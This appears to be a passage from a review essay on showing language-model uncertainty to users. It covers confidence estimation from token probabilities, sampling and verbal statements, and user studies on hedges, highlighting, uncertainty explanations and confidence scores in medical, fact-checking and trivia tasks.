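Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced over-trust. But lower trust in every answer is only a change in response bias unless it leads people to check the answers. Kim and colleagues also argue that users may overlook information placed beside the conversation, whereas a hedge is part of the answer they are reading.

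Both teams compared answers that expressed uncertainty with answers that didn't. Neither team tested a group that saw only a fixed notice, so their results are only indirect evidence for choosing between the two displays.

### Where confidence in an answer comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities offer one way to estimate the model's confidence in an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add to 100%. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

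Villavicencio and colleagues calculated a figure for each word instead. They averaged the logarithms of its token probabilities and converted the result back:

word uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log-probability)

If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is 29%. This figure measures how predictable the wording was, which can differ from how likely the statement is to be true. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would also fit, and a common misconception can be made up entirely of predictable words.

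Developers can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question ten times and counting how many answers have the same meaning. If seven agree, the confidence is 70%. This works with open-ended text, but a model that gives the same false answer every time will get 100% confidence.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage or let it hedge in words. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* calls stated percentages promising because they work with any model and cost little. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that developers can't always use the alternatives, because companies often hide the token probabilities and generating many answers to each question is expensive.

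However, Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which token probabilities tracked correctness better than the percentages models gave when asked. Tao and colleagues found that most leading models, including GPT-5, did poorly at expressing confidence in words, although careful prompts improved the results. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of this research, describes stated uncertainty as extremely variable, inconsistently calibrated and heavily influenced by the conversation and the subject.

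A phrase such as "fairly confident" can also mean different things in different subjects. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's accuracy when it used a given phrase stayed fairly stable across similar questions but not on unfamiliar kinds of question. A user who has learned what "fairly confident" means in answers about history may therefore misjudge it in answers about medicine.

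Even token probabilities are far from perfect. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 78% for a version of GPT-4o, compared with 50% by chance. These models are old, but newer ones don't always do better. GPT-5-mini's scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the deception questions that Xu and colleagues used.

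### Hedges in answers to medical questions

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to hedges. They recruited 404 people on Mechanical Turk, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were right.

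Some answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for another ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| What people saw | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Right answers | Relied on their own web search |
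|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| Some first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects that weren't significant. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment is only weak evidence that first-person hedges protect people better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

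People without the AI did best because nearly all of them searched the web and the AI was designed to be right only half the time. With a more accurate assistant, people who used it could easily do better than those who didn't.

Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, even though the hedges were random and so couldn't help anyone identify the wrong answers. It rose for both hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw no hedges was right on 63.9%. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, much as an effective standing warning might.

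The published percentages also show what a hedge does to a single answer. They come from an exploratory analysis, so the break-even points in the last column are rough:

| Kind of hedge | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | Hedge pays off if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | −3.0 points | +8.4 points | 26% |
| Impersonal | −11.7 points | +15.2 points | 43% |

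The last column assumes both kinds of error are equally harmful. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, putting a first-person hedge on every answer would lower users' accuracy by about two points, and an impersonal one would lower it by nine. Hedges are useful on doubtful answers, so using them well requires knowing which answers are doubtful. This calculation leaves out the wider effect on people's caution, which could make a few hedges more useful than they appear in the table.

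Participants also disagreed about why the system hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human. People who interpret a hedge in either of the last two ways have little reason to check the answer.

### What people infer from fluent wording

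Most answers have no hedge, and people then judge them by how they read. Steyvers and colleagues had 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. People generally overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, giving a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the model's hidden probabilities. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and about 1.0 for the probabilities.

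Most of the useful information in the probabilities was therefore missing from the text, or present in a form that readers couldn't use. In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length of the explanations, from one sentence without reasons to a full explanation. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 9, 34 and 115 words.

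People's estimates rose with each step in stated certainty, as they should if the words are accurate. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that gives long explanations can therefore gain more trust than its accuracy justifies, even if the explanations contain nothing false.

The researchers simulated what accurate wording might achieve by keeping only the ratings in which the stated certainty matched the model's hidden probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its probabilities.

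But their decisions didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like Emil in the earlier example, they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. To use the warning, they needed to look up the answer or ask someone, which the experiment didn't allow.

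People can tell certainty phrases apart fairly well when the differences are large. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's". The order is less predictable in the middle of the scale, where the figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". A designer who wants to express 60% and 80% confidence in words would have to test the phrases first.

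A moderately unsure tone may also help for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a 2025 experiment, 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model. Medium uncertainty in its wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate its advice was. If that result holds for other tasks, users will give higher ratings to assistants that always sound moderately unsure, even though a constant tone helps them tell good answers from bad ones no more than a fixed notice does.

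### One answer with many claims

A classifier's confidence refers to a single label, but a chatbot's answer may contain ten claims. If each claim is 95% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A display could honestly show either figure, and users may not know which one they are seeing.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were correct. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty value for each. The last group saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker shades for higher uncertainty.

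| Where uncertainty appeared | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | No increase in agreement, and less confidence in one's own answer |
| Each argument | No increase in agreement, less confidence in one's own answer, and less use of web searches and links |
| Each word | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The word highlighting was meant to expose doubt, but it made people agree more, probably because most words in a typical answer are predictable, so most of the text looks safe. The argument diagram may have looked so much like a check that people felt less need to check the answer themselves. That would be a serious drawback, because the diagram's figures came from the same model as the answer.

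The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The bar and the diagram used the model's own stated figures, the highlighting used token probabilities, and the three graphics looked nothing alike. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level needs its own method. But the extra agreement could have come from the colours or the type of score instead of the focus on single words.

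### Explaining why the model is uncertain

If a number isn't enough, a system could give reasons for its uncertainty. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*. The experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They had 208 people judge eight claims with help from a language model. Everyone saw the model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Another read a normal explanation of the verdict, and a third read none.

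For each claim, people chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The explanations made no significant difference:

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |

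People reported using the documents in 68% of decisions and the certainty score in 31%, and nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. The researchers had balanced the materials so that correct and wrong verdicts were equally common at high and low certainty, so the documents could help people find the errors but the score couldn't. If the scores had been informative, people might have relied on them more than on the documents.

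The score was also easy to misread. In one example, the model judged a claim false "with 31% certainty", which a reader could take to mean that the claim was probably true. But the score was based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible answers. If certainty was one minus the entropy in bits, 31% would mean that the model gave "false" a probability of about 82%.

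### Confidence scores in a trivia tournament

Experts can find confidence scores less useful than other signs of quality. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On questions that allowed discussion, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores before settling on a final answer.

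The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, which is higher than the 78% they would have reached by always choosing the better of the two AI answers. But confidence was a weak predictor of whether a team switched to an AI's answer. The researchers judged from recordings of the games that teams based 55% of their revised decisions on agreement between the AI systems, 35% on their own knowledge and only 2.2% on confidence scores.

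A score can influence people without anyone mentioning it, so 2.2% may be too low. But the players had good reason to ignore the scores, because when the team and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was little better than chance. Different people had built the 16 systems, and the scores weren't on a common scale. On one question, a system gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while its teammate gave the right one with 87% confidence.

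Players could judge confidence for themselves by looking at whether answers agreed, but agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team missed the chance to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time. The scores were not assigned at random, so the study can't show what effect well-calibrated scores would have had.

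### Users who never see the results

The trivia players knew nothing about the AI systems at the start, but they kept learning how their AI teammates had performed and soon preferred the more accurate ones when choosing teammates. When two AI systems disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right answer rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The players had in effect built their own overall ratings of the systems and learned when to depart from them.

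Li and Steyvers' participants received feedback, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a legal deadline may never find out whether the answer was right. Without feedback, they can't learn that "fairly confident" means 60%, and they have little reason to doubt a fluent answer that caused no visible problem.

Users can also misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, on LSAT-style logic problems. In the first, people using a language model scored about three points above a comparison standard but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Users who judge an assistant by such impressions will give it too high an overall rating. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't include the figure needed to correct that rating.
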